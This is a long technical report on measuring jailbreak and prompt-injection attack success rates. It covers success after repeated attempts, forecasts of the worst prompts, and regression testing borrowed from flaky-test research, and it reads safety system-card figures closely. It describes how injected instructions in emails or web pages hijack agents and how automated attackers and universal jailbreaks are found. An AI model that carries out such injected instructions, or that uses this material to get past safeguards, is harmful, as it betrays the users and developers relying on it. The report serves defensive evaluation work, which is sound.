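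*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes both parts of this picture. If p is roughly log-normal across prompts, very low values of p are rarer than a power law requires, and the exponent keeps rising slowly as k grows. Biroli attacked two Qwen2.5 models with 400 AdvBench prompts, trying each one 10,000 times. Every attempt added fresh random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. On the 7B model, the exponent rose from 0.49 at 100 attempts to 0.89 at 3,000 with one judge, and from 0.24 to 0.65 with a stricter one.

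A rising exponent doesn't by itself rule out a beta distribution. If α is 1 and β is 300, the unbroken share after k attempts is exactly 300/(300 + k), and its exponent climbs from 0.09 at 30 attempts to 0.91 at 3,000. But the exponent levels off once k is well above β. With the more lenient judge, Biroli's fit for the 7B model implies an average p of about 6%, so β should be no more than about 16 unless α is above 1. With β that small, the exponent should have leveled off within a few hundred attempts, but it didn't.

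Biroli also compared forecasts, fitting each curve to results for up to 100 noisy versions of each prompt and predicting up to 10,000. With the lenient judge, the log-normal fit missed the unbroken share by a factor of about 1.2 on average, while a beta fit missed it by a factor of about 1.6 on the 3B model and 1.9 on the 7B. This supports the log-normal shape, as does the fact that Feng and colleagues' formula tends to predict too little success. Biroli's comparison doesn't show that a log-normal fit works from 100 attempts, because Biroli drew 300 responses to each of the 100 noisy versions, so the forecast of 10,000 attempts used 30,000 responses per prompt.

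Biroli attributes the exponential growth to the fact that every test set is finite. In a set of 400 prompts, one is the hardest to break. Once nearly all the others have broken, the unbroken share depends only on that prompt and falls exponentially. In random subsets of the 400 prompts, exponential growth began later when the subset was larger.

Repeating the GCG or AutoDAN experiment on larger and larger sets of similar prompts could distinguish between the two accounts. The crossover will keep moving to higher k if Biroli is right, but will settle near 1/μ if Halder and colleagues are right. Biroli's data can't distinguish between them, because Biroli's theory covers only attacks that alter the prompt at random and independently each time, and Biroli excludes GCG and AutoDAN from it.

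The judge could also produce a crossover. Biroli saw one on the 3B model after about 100 attempts when IBM's Granite Guardian was the judge, but none within 10,000 attempts with the stricter HarmBench classifier. Biroli hand-checked 97 responses to the 20 hardest prompts, all flagged only by Granite, and found that 2 were harmful. Granite was wrongly flagging about 1.4% of the responses to those prompts, which gave even the hardest ones a minimum observed success rate. Such a minimum is what makes growth exponential in Halder and colleagues' formula, so the hits in their experiment would need to be checked by hand too.

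### Forecasting prompts that nobody has sent yet

So far the prompts have stayed the same while k grew. A developer about to release a model has another problem, because users will send prompts that nobody has tested. Jones and colleagues forecast the worst-query risk, the highest p among a large number of future prompts, from a much smaller sample. They call the p of a prompt its elicitation probability. The method has four steps:

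1. Estimate p for every prompt in the sample.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. For the ten highest scores, fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of one in 100,000, say, to forecast the highest score among 100,000 prompts, and convert it back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes how the largest of many random values behave. It means that every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies ln(1/p) for the worst prompt by the same factor. If the worst prompt in 100 has a p of one in a million and the worst in 1,000 has a p of one in 10,000, ln(1/p) has shrunk by a third. Shrinking it by a third again gives a p of 0.2% for the worst prompt in 10,000, and once more gives 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

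Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The target models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, all from 2024. In most tests, p was the probability that the target model would write one particular harmful text, which they calculated directly from the model's token probabilities.

Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 requests, made from a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes tested, the figure was 72%. The average error across all sizes was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of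 a line to the top ten.

The probability of one exact text understates the danger, since a model can give the same instructions in many wordings. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 requests and checked them for a telltale keyword. They correctly predicted whether the highest p would exceed 50% in three quarters of cases. The experiment required at least a million responses, and 100 responses per request are too few to measure a p much below 1%. Jones and colleagues suggest importance sampling to reduce the number of responses needed.

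The line also depends on only ten prompts, so a different sample can give a noticeably different forecast. The method assumes that future prompts resemble the tested ones and that attackers don't adapt. If an attacker studies the refusals and writes better prompts, the line can't be used to predict how often those prompts will succeed.

### Checking an extrapolation on held-out attempts

A tester with 100 runs of each prompt can test the formula before relying on it. They fit α and β to ten randomly chosen runs of each prompt, predict ASR@90, and compare the prediction with the result of the other 90 runs. The two sets of runs must not overlap, or chance successes in the shared runs would make the prediction look more accurate than it is. Repeating this with other random sets of ten shows how much of the error is due to chance.

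A prediction that misses badly is a good reason to drop the formula, but a close match is weaker evidence in its favor. For example, in the table of invented populations, the curves with and without unbreakable prompts are nearly the same up to 100 attempts and then separate.

To test the range beyond 100 attempts, a tester only needs to make new attempts at the prompts that have never succeeded, because the others already count as broken. With 159 prompts and an ASR@100 of 74%, about 42 would be left. Making another 900 attempts at each would take at most 37,800 attempts, compared with 143,100 for the whole set, and the tester can stop working on a prompt at its first confirmed success. Based on the populations in the table, about 25 of the 42 would break under the plain beta distribution, 14 under the one with unbreakable prompts and 36 under the log-normal. Chance would typically shift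 these numbers by only two or three, so the result should show which curve to trust, at least up to 1,000 attempts.

If the forecast is meant to cover other prompts, the tester should also hold out prompts, fitting the curve to half of the prompts and predicting the results for the other half. When Biroli did this with the two stricter sets of labels, the log-normal fit predicted the share of prompts left unbroken to within a factor of 1.2 on average, while the beta fit was off by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6.

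A person needs to confirm every new success, because false positives add up over 900 attempts. A judge with a false positive rate of 0.1% would mark about 25 of the 42 prompts as broken even if none could be broken, which is also the number the plain beta distribution predicts.

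## Tracking intermittent jailbreaks across patches: methods from flaky-test research

A developer who patches a jailbreak has to retest it on every later version, because new training or a changed filter can bring it back. The result of each retest is partly random. Software engineers have a similar problem with flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on unchanged code. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) draws this comparison for AI agents and notes that nobody has a comprehensive framework for managing the randomness, so testers have to borrow from ordinary software testing. A software test fails when it finds a problem, so a test failure corresponds to a successful jailbreak attempt.

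### How software teams handle flaky tests

When a test fails, developers usually start by rerunning it. *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (Haben, Habchi and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser, reruns a failed test up to five times and accepts the new code if any rerun passes. Reruns use a lot of computing time and don't always reveal that a failure is flaky. *230,439 Test Failures Later* (Alshammari, Ammann and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which the rerun feature of Maven, a common build tool, confirmed only 23% of flaky failures as flaky.

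A team may quarantine a test that keeps failing, so that it no longer runs or no longer blocks a release. At Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, a program recommends disabling a test after 150 failures in 21 days, and people review the recommendation, according to Mozilla's *Auto-tools/Projects/Stockwell/disable-recommended*. But gbrown, in *[stockwell disabled] can hide on-going failures*, a report in Mozilla's bug tracker, warned that a test marked as disabled may keep failing on other platforms while the staff who watch for failures become more tolerant of it.

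Teams can also fix the cause of a flaky test once they find it. *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (Gruber, Lukasczyk and colleagues, 2021) ran each of 876,186 tests from 22,352 open-source projects 400 times, 200 in a fixed order and 200 in random orders. It found 7,571 flaky tests (0.86%) in 1,006 projects. Of the flaky tests, 59% depended on which other tests had run before them, and 28% failed because of infrastructure problems, such as a package that didn't install. Most of the other 13% involved network connections or random numbers.

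To identify infrastructure problems, Gruber and colleagues split the fixed-order runs into ten blocks of 20, hours apart and on different machines. If a test's results changed between blocks but never within one, they attributed the changes to infrastructure. The same check works for jailbreaks. If a prompt succeeds in all 20 runs on Monday and in none on Tuesday, sampling is very unlikely to explain the difference, and the model, a filter or the judge has probably changed.

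### How many reruns expose a flaky test

If a test passes with probability P and fails with probability F on each run, Gruber and colleagues give the chance that n independent runs expose it as flaky as

1 − (1 − F)ⁿ − (1 − P)ⁿ + (1 − P − F)ⁿ.

The two subtracted terms are the chances of seeing no failure and of seeing no pass. The last term adds back the case where every run skips the test, because that case was subtracted twice. A jailbreak tester needs only the first two terms, which are the detection formula from earlier, because a prompt that succeeds every time is the worst case, even though it isn't flaky.

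From this formula, Gruber and colleagues concluded that it takes 170 reruns to be 95% confident that a passing test isn't flaky, leaving aside tests whose results depend on the order they run in. But that 95% is the chance that 170 runs would expose the median flaky test in their data, which must have given its rarer result in about 1.7% of runs. A test that fails once in 1,000 runs has an 84% chance of passing all 170.

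The 170 also depends on the number of runs, since 200 runs in a fixed order will miss most tests that fail less than once in 1,000 runs. In *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software*, Kim, Khoramrokh and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) ran the tests of Qiskit Terra, a library for programming quantum computers, 10,000 times on each of 23 releases. Of 27,026 tests, 62 were flaky, with a median failure rate of 9 in 10,000. A test with that rate would need about 3,300 runs to have a 95% chance of failing at least once. The two studies covered different software, but more runs will find rarer failures in any software, and a list of known jailbreaks will be likewise incomplete for those that rarely succeed.

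Kim and colleagues calculated the chance of catching a rare failure with different numbers of reruns:

| True failure rate | 50 reruns | 100 reruns | 1,000 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.9% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Running every test thousands of times after every change would cost too much, so they recommend a few reruns after each change, more every night, and the most before a release or for tests with a history of flakiness.

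They also recommend keeping that history across releases, because 52 of the 62 flaky tests were flaky in more than one release. Four releases had no flaky tests, which they interpret as "no flakiness detected at this budget". But chance can't fully explain these results. One of the four came between releases with 21 and 18 flaky tests, and a test with the median failure rate has only about a 0.01% chance of passing 10,000 times in a row, so the code or the test conditions must have differed. Similarly, finding no successful jailbreaks with a prompt on one model version is a poor reason to stop testing it on the next.

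### Scores based on a test's history

Kowalczyk, Nair and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling and Ranking Flaky Tests at Apple*, ranked tests by entropy and flip rate. Entropy measures how evenly the results are split between passes and failures. If q is the share of failures, entropy is −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q), which ranges from 0 to 1. The flip rate is the share of consecutive pairs of runs with different results. (Larsen's flip rate, described earlier, is the share of prompts whose label changed at all.) They report that their models reduced flakiness by 44% while losing less than 1% in fault detection.

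These invented histories, each of 20 attempts at one jailbreak, show what the scores do and don't capture:

| History | Success rate | Entropy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 successes, then 10 refusals | 50% | 1.00 | 5% |
| 10 successes and 10 refusals, in random order | 50% | 1.00 | about 53% |
| 2 successes and 18 refusals, in random order | 10% | 0.47 | about 19% |
| 18 successes and 2 refusals, in random order | 90% | 0.47 | about 19% |

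Neither score can replace the success rate, since both would stay the same if a patch cut the success rate from 90% to 10%. The flip rate can still help check whether p stayed constant. If attempts are independent and p is constant, the outcome should flip about 2p(1 − p) of the time, so a much lower rate, as in the first row, suggests that p changed partway through.

A study at BMW shows the limits of recording only test results. In *Practical Flaky Test Prediction using Common Code Evolution and Test History Data*, Gruber, Heine and colleagues (2023) tried to tell flaky tests from tests that had found a real fault. Using a flip rate that gave more weight to recent runs, they reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 68.8%. The company's existing rule, based on whether a test had failed five times in a row, scored 67.3%. Adding two facts about recent code changes raised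 the score to 95.5%. That figure is probably optimistic, because they used only 200 test histories and chose the two facts with the same data. But the improvement makes sense, since a result that changes when nothing else has changed is probably random. A jailbreak history should therefore record every change to the model, filters, system prompt and judge.

Facebook (now Meta) estimates how flaky each test is instead of sorting tests into flaky and reliable. The model in Facebook's *Probabilistic Flakiness* (2020) has two unknowns for each test. One, b, is the probability that the code or an outside service is in a bad state, in which case the test fails. The other, f, is the probability that the test fails even in a good state, and this is the flakiness score. If the system retries each failure once, and the state stays the same in between, the possible results are

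pass: (1 − b)(1 − f)

fail, then pass: (1 − b) × f × (1 − f)

fail twice: b + (1 − b) × f².

With b at 2% and f at 5%, about 2.2% of tests fail twice, and 89% of those double failures come from a bad state. With f at 50%, that share falls to 8%, so two failures are weak evidence about the code. Facebook estimates a range of plausible values for b and f from each test's recent results, with no extra runs. If a test's score rises, its owner gets a ticket, and if the test gets much worse, the system stops selecting it to check code changes.

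Facebook also found that each testing framework adds some flakiness, from well under 1% for small tests to 10% for some large ones. Engineers measure this baseline flakiness by running the simplest possible test. The equivalent for jailbreaks is the judge's false positive rate, which testers can estimate by running prompts that the model reliably refuses and checking by hand any responses the judge marks as jailbreaks.

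### What happens when teams ignore flaky failures

Haben and colleagues tested published methods for predicting which tests are flaky on 10,000 consecutive Chromium builds (versions compiled for testing), covering about nine months. The methods' flaky labels were correct 99.2% of the time, yet a team that ignored failures of the tests labeled flaky would have missed about 76% of the real faults. This can happen because flaky failures are so common. If 10,000 failures are flaky and 100 reveal real faults, a method that labels 9,840 of the first group and 76 of the second as flaky has a precision of 99.2% (9,840 of 9,916).

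Haben and colleagues found that more than a third of the real faults were caught by tests that had been flaky at some point, so a test's history of flakiness is no reason to dismiss its next failure. But they counted a fault as real only if the test failed on every rerun. They therefore classified intermittent bugs, the kind most like a jailbreak, as flakiness.

In *The impact of failing, flaky, and high failure tests*, Rahman and Rigby (2018) found that Firefox builds that had passed every test had a median of two user crash reports. Builds with flaky tests had a median of 514 for beta versions and 234 for full releases. This association doesn't support treating flaky failures as harmless, but it may not be causal, because more widely used builds would tend to collect more crash reports whatever their test results. Alshammari and colleagues describe the result as what happened "when developers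 ignored failures of flaky tests", which makes it sound more causal than it is.

### Where the analogy breaks down

A flaky failure is often a fault in the test, such as a timeout that is too short, while the product works properly. Facebook's engineers trust a pass and treat a failure as "merely a hint to run the test again". A harmful response is itself the defect once a person has confirmed it, so a jailbreak tester should instead trust that result and run the prompt again after a refusal.

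Chromium's retry rule would miss many intermittent jailbreaks. It blocks new code only if the first run and all five reruns fail, so a jailbreak that works with probability p on each attempt would block a release with probability p⁶. A jailbreak that works half the time would block a release only 1.6% of the time, and one that works 90% of the time would get through in almost half of tests. Gruber and colleagues found that a single rerun is usually enough to show that a failure was flaky. Similarly, a single retry of a jailbreak with a low p will usually produce a refusal, which shows only that p is below 100%.

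The second difference is that many flaky tests have a cause that engineers can remove, while language models sample their responses by design. *AgentAssay* treats the randomness of AI agents as a feature that tests must accommodate. A developer can still lower p with better training or filters, but chance will still decide which attempts succeed. Using a fixed random seed, which repaired three of the flaky Qiskit tests, would be a mistake here because the test would become stable while users still got random responses.

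However, fixing flaky tests and fixing jailbreaks are more alike than they seem. Of the 62 flaky tests that Kim and colleagues found, 54 stopped being flaky after developers removed or rewrote the code under test, often as part of wider changes. Jailbreaks may likewise disappear when a developer retrains a model for other reasons, without anyone learning why the jailbreaks worked.

Finally, attackers can repeat a prompt 1,000 times in the hope of triggering a failure, which ordinary software users don't do. Software teams can reasonably tolerate a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs if it does little damage. When a jailbreak could cause serious harm, the developer has to consider how many attempts an attacker could make.

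So methods for measuring and recording flaky-test failures also apply to jailbreaks, but rules for dismissing failures don't. Quarantine is acceptable only in a weak form, where a developer may release a model with a known jailbreak but should keep testing the prompt and reporting its rate.

### A regression test for jailbreaks

A regression test checks whether a change has brought back an old problem or made an existing one worse. For jailbreaks, it starts with a register of every prompt that has produced a confirmed harmful response. The register records the number of successes and attempts for each version of the model, as Mozilla's *Debugging Intermittent Test Failures* does when it shows a test's record as "5 failures in 2740 pushes". The counts for different versions should stay separate because the success rate, p, may have changed between them. The first entry for a prompt should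 come from fresh runs, since the runs that uncovered it overstate its success rate.

**Budgets.** The number of reruns should depend on the prompt's past success rate. Mozilla's guide makes the same point about checking a repair: the number of reruns needed depends on how often the test used to fail. Kim and colleagues suggest a cautious version, which uses the lower limit of the Wilson interval instead of the observed rate. This table gives the runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one success if p hasn't changed:

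| Past record | Runs needed, using the observed rate | Runs needed, using the Wilson lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| 30/100 | 9 | 13 |
| 3/10 | 9 | 27 |
| 10/100 | 29 | 53 |
| 1/100 | 299 | about 1,700 |
| 1/10,000 | about 30,000 | about 169,000 |

The last two rows mostly reflect how imprecise an estimate of p from a single success is. If the old version is still available, more runs on it would narrow the interval and could save many runs on later versions.

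Suppose a register has 200 prompts, of which 40 have past rates of at least 20%, 60 have rates between 2% and 20%, and 100 have lower rates. The developer could use three tiers:

| When | Prompts | Runs of each | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every change | The 40 with the highest rates | 15 | 600 |
| Every night | The 100 with rates of at least 2% | 150 | 15,000 |
| Before a release | The other 100, in addition to the nightly test | 1,500 | 150,000 |

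The three tiers have lower limits of 20%, 2% and 0.2%. If a prompt's success rate is still at or above its tier's limit, that tier's runs have at least a 95% chance of producing a success. Most of the cost comes from testing the rarest jailbreaks, so a developer with less money might run the last tier only for the most dangerous requests. Every run in the budget counts, whatever the earlier runs produced.

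**Alerts.** An alert should depend on a change in the success rate, not on a single verdict. Suppose all 200 prompts succeed 5% of the time on every version, and the developer runs each one 20 times per version. If an alert goes off whenever a prompt succeeds after never succeeding on the previous version, each new version will trigger about 46 false alarms, and about 46 other prompts will appear to have been fixed. A success is still worth recording and checking by hand, but it doesn't show that the new version is worse.

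A better rule would be to raise an alert when a prompt succeeds at least six times in 20. If p is still 5%, at least one of the 200 prompts will trigger an alert in only about 7% of versions. If a change has raised a prompt's p to 60%, the rule will almost always catch it. The rule will miss small increases, so the developer should also track the average success rate across the register. If p rises from 5% to 7% on every prompt, each will produce only 0.4 more successes on average, but the overall rate will rise by about four standard errors.

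Comparing each version only with the previous one can miss a slow increase in a jailbreak's success rate. Suppose a prompt succeeds in 0 of 100 runs just after a patch, 2 of 100 on the next version and 7 of 100 on the next. Fisher's exact test, used earlier for patches, gives p-values of 0.50 and 0.17 for the two steps, but 0.014 for the first version against the last. The developer should therefore also compare each version with a fixed baseline, such as the first version after the patch.

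*AgentAssay* adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", for tests with too few runs to decide between pass and fail. If a developer's limit for a prompt is a p of 5%, a result of 0/20 is inconclusive rather than a pass, because the 95% upper bound on p is 14%.

**New wordings.** Programs don't normally learn from their own tests, but developers may train a model or filter on the prompts in the register. The model could then refuse the exact wording of an old jailbreak but still comply with a close paraphrase. To detect this, the developer should keep several paraphrases of each prompt out of training and run them alongside the original. If the original's success rate falls to zero while the paraphrases' rate stays at 10%, the patch has blocked only the original wording.

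## Reading and writing a report of attack success rates

People outside an AI company rarely see its test records. They usually see a system card, the safety report published with a new model, or a news story about one. A success rate in a system card can be any of the quantities described earlier, and readers often have to search several pages to find out which.

Anthropic publishes unusually detailed figures on attack success rates, many of them for prompt injection, which is closely related to jailbreaking. In prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in an email, web page or file, and an AI agent that reads it while working for someone else may carry it out. The same statistical methods apply as for jailbreaks, because each attempt either succeeds or fails, partly by chance.

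### One system card in detail

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, covers two versions of one model that differ only in their safeguards. The table lists the card's main tests of Fable 5.1, with refusal rates converted to attack success rates. "Filters" are the classifiers that block dangerous requests, and "probes" are extra classifiers that check whatever the agent reads for injected instructions.

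| Test | Success rate | Prompts or scenarios | Attempts at each | Attacks | Safeguards | Judge | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection benchmark | 0.1% at k = 1, 0.7% at k = 10, 1.0% at k = 15 | 37 scenarios, 1,804 attacks | Not stated | Fixed | Filters on, probes off | Not stated | Not stated |
| Injection, coding (older attacker) | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 40 | 200 | Trained on these scenarios | Filters on, probes off | Not stated | Not stated |
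| Injection, coding (newer attacker) | 56.87% of attempts, 38 of 40 scenarios | 40 | 200 | Trained on these scenarios | Filters on, probes off | Not stated | Not stated |
| Injection, computer use | 0.07% of attempts, 2 of 14 scenarios | 14 | 200 | Trained on these scenarios | Filters on, probes off | Not stated | Not stated |
| Injection, web browsing | 2.64% of attempts, 10 of 110 scenarios | 110 | 10 | Fixed, found on an older model | Filters on, probes off | Automatic check | Not stated |
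| Malicious coding requests | 9.7% of attempts | 61 | 10 | Fixed | Off | Not stated | Not stated |
| Harmful requests, no system prompt | 5.33% | Not stated | Not stated | Fixed | Off | Not stated | ±0.73 points |

The per-attempt injection rates run from under 0.1% to 57% for the same model, mostly because the attacks differ. For the coding and computer-use tests, the security firm Gray Swan trained an automated attacker called Shade on the test scenarios, using earlier Claude models, and then ran it unchanged. Anthropic calls this a deliberately permissive test, since real attackers don't know the exact setup they will face and risk detection each time they try. The 57% comes from a stress test, so it greatly overstates the risk to an ordinary user. Tests with fixed attacks can understate the risk. Anthropic warns that they can give "a false sense of security", because a model may resist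 known attacks and still fall to new ones.

The 9.7% for malicious coding requests is a mean per-attempt rate. Someone who tries each request ten times would succeed at least once on between 9.7% and 64% of them, depending on how the successes are spread over the 61 prompts. Anthropic ran every prompt ten times, so it could publish the exact figure without new tests.

### Which model gave the answer

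Instead of blocking a suspicious request, Fable 5.1's filters may pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer. In the coding test with the older attacker, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of those, and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. With the newer attacker, Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of the requests, and Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 itself, again without a successful attack.

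All the successes in the table's 9.26% and 56.87% rates were therefore against Opus 4.8. Those rates are still the right figures for a customer, who gets both models together, but they are of little use for judging Fable 5.1 alone. If the attempts were independent, the 369 clean results give a one-sided upper bound of about 0.8% on Fable 5.1's attack success rate. That bound applies only to requests that the filters let through, which may have carried the weaker attacks.

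A change in how a developer handles requests can make a model look far more vulnerable than before. Digital Applied (2026), summarizing Anthropic's June card for the earlier Fable 5, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding. The September card gives 9.70% for the same model, with Opus 4.8 handling 99% of the requests. The fallback to Opus 4.8 probably isn't the whole explanation, because Digital Applied gives only 2.09% for Opus 4.8 in June. The attacker or the settings probably changed as well.

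According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, several independent organizations had the same problem with Fable 5 and couldn't fully evaluate it because it refused some prompts or routed them to Opus 4.8. Some also withheld their private test prompts because of Anthropic's data retention policy. When a product can switch models, a report should give the share of requests that each model answered and the successful attacks against each, as the September card does for several tests.

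### Success after several attempts

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, an early official example of repeated testing. Its staff tested prompt injection on an agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Attacks developed specifically for that model raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. In a separate comparison, making 25 attempts instead of one raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If p had been 57% for every case, practically all of them would have succeeded within 25 attempts, so p must have been close to zero for some cases.

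Anthropic has reported injection success at several attempt counts since at least November 2025, when it published its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5. These are some of the figures since then:

| Model and date | Test | One attempt | More attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Strong injection attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% at 10, 63.0% at 100 |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Computer use, with thinking | 17.8% | 78.6% at 200 |
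| Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Gray Swan's benchmark | 0.1% | 0.7% at 10, 1.0% at 15 |

The first row shows why it is worth publishing results for the extra attempt counts. Putting 4.7% into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives 38% for ten attempts, which is fairly close to the actual figure, but 99% for 100 attempts, against an actual 63%. It is less clear what the row measures, because The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* attributes the numbers to a Gray Swan benchmark of "very strong" attacks, while VentureBeat presents them as results for coding.

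The figures for Opus 4.6 come from a later VentureBeat article, which adds that safeguards lowered the 78.6% to 57.1%. Those percentages match 11/14 and 8/14, and Anthropic's September test of computer use also had 14 scenarios, so they probably come from 14 scenarios. If so, the Wilson intervals are 52% to 92% without safeguards and 33% to 79% with them. Even if the safeguards protected three scenarios and made none worse, chance alone would make all three changes go in the same direction a quarter of the time.

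The benchmark figures for Fable 5.1 depend on only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs. The other injection tests in the September card give the share of scenarios with at least one success in 200 attempts (or ten, for browsing), which is the same as ASR@200 or ASR@10. So Anthropic still reports the effect of repeated attempts, but the largest k on the benchmark is now 15, which is too few to show what an attacker who keeps trying could do.

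In July 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark for Claude Opus 5. The September card gives 4.8% for the same model and number of attempts. Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks in between, so the two numbers don't form a trend.

The benchmark's attacks come from Gray Swan's public competitions, and Anthropic also leaves out the models that contestants attacked there. Contestants tailor their attacks to a particular model, so those models tend to score worse. Leaving them out makes the comparison fairer, but it removes older models that readers might want as a baseline. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without injection-specific safeguards, while other companies' public services may have had extra protection.

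Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September 22, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test. But Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that the model got worse at resisting malicious instructions in text that users paste in. A low attack success rate for web pages is therefore little evidence of how often attacks in pasted text succeed.

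The newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, are again one model with two sets of safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so a report can't use one version's attack success rate for the other. Their November system card still covers prompt injection and includes testing by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), according to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

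### Scores, saturated tests and single successes

According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 has one section on prompt injection. The section covers known attacks on connectors, which link the model to services such as email, and reports a robustness score where higher is better. Readers can't convert such a score to an ASR@k without knowing how the successes were spread over the attacks.

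A near-perfect score on known attacks may also mean that the test has become too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have saturated commonly used robustness tests. OpenAI therefore trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, through self-play to find new weaknesses. A success rate measured with such an attacker depends on the attacker's skill as well as the model's robustness, so a report needs to state the attacker's version and how many attempts it had.

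PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* describes itself as the only known benchmark with a successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. A single success doesn't show how often attacks work. PromptArmor sells security services and advertises its high success rates against every provider's models, so it has a reason to keep the attacks that work and drop the rest. Selecting attacks this way is useful for finding weaknesses but makes the resulting rate a poor estimate of everyday risk.

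### What two successes in 2,800 attempts can show

In the computer-use test, two of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and five of 2,800 against Opus 5. Anthropic says the difference can't be distinguished from noise, and two calculations that treat the attempts as independent support this. The 95% Wilson intervals overlap (0.02% to 0.26% for Fable 5.1 and 0.08% to 0.42% for Opus 5), and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.45.

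The earlier Fable 5 had a success rate of 2.50%, or 70 successes in 2,800 attempts, compared with two successes for Fable 5.1. That difference would be decisive if the attempts were independent, but the 2,800 attempts are 200 at each of only 14 scenarios. Attacks succeeded in six scenarios against Fable 5 and in two against Fable 5.1, and whether that difference could be luck depends on which scenarios they were.

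Suppose the two scenarios in which attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 are among the six in which they succeeded against Fable 5, and Fable 5 did worse in all six. If the models were equally robust, a 6–0 split in either direction would happen about 3% of the time. If the two scenarios are not among the six, the split is 6–2, and equally robust models would produce a split at least that lopsided 29% of the time. Publishing each model's successes by scenario would show which case is true.

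Fable 5.1 did much better than Fable 5 on these 14 scenarios, but this is weaker evidence about computer use in general. With two of 14 scenarios broken, the share of similar scenarios that would break within 200 attempts could be from 4% to 40%. The results don't support ranking Fable 5.1 above Opus 5.

Adding a safeguard can appear to help the attacker. In the coding test, the older attacker's success rate against Claude Sonnet 5 without thinking was 0.15% with the probes off (12 of 8,000 attempts) and 0.20% with them on (16 of 8,000). Chance easily explains the difference. The card marks the best score in each column in bold, with a warning that the bolding ignores the margin of error.

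**Margins near 0% and 100%.** The same card gives margins of error for ordinary harmful requests, but some of them are misleading. On 300 election-related requests, the model's harmless response rate was 99.67% with a margin of 0.66 points, which puts the upper end above 100% because the Wald interval is unreliable near the limits. For the same result, one harmful response in 300, the Wilson interval for the harmful rate is 0.06% to 1.9%. Several other models have a rate of "100%" with no margin, although 300 prompts with no harmful responses are still consistent with a harmful rate of up to 1%.

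The same caution applies to Opus 5's result for browser agents. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, which means attacks of the same kind, with the same number of attempts, could still succeed in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios (the 95% upper bound).

News reports can leave out even more detail. When Anthropic brought back Fable 5 in July 2026 after US export controls, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that a new classifier blocked a known jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". A case could be an attempt, a prompt or a wording. If the classifier misses 1% of attempts at random, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting past it at least once. If it always blocks 99% of wordings and never blocks the other 1%, repeating a blocked wording will never work, but changing it might.

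### Hours of effort, bounties and universal jailbreaks

A success rate doesn't show how hard it was to find the attack. The best jailbreak known for each of two models may have a 50% chance of working on each attempt, even though one took ten minutes to find and the other took a month.

UK AISI measures this directly by recording how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on a wide range of forbidden requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compared two models released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took about ten minutes on the first and more than seven hours on the second.

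That is a difference of about 40 times, but it is a very rough estimate if each figure comes from one search. If searches have a constant chance of success per minute, the 95% interval for the true ratio runs from about 1 to about 1,600. The second model was probably harder to break, but the size of the improvement is almost unknown. More teams working separately would narrow the interval, just as more attempts do for a rate.

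Anthropic also reports that testers from the company Trajectory Labs worked on Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards for about 74 hours and made more than 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak. The rule of three works for hours as well as attempts. If such testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant hourly rate, 74 hours without one imply, with 95% confidence, that finding one takes at least about 25 hours on average. The 6,500 requests can't be used in the same way, because each depended on what the testers had learned from earlier ones.

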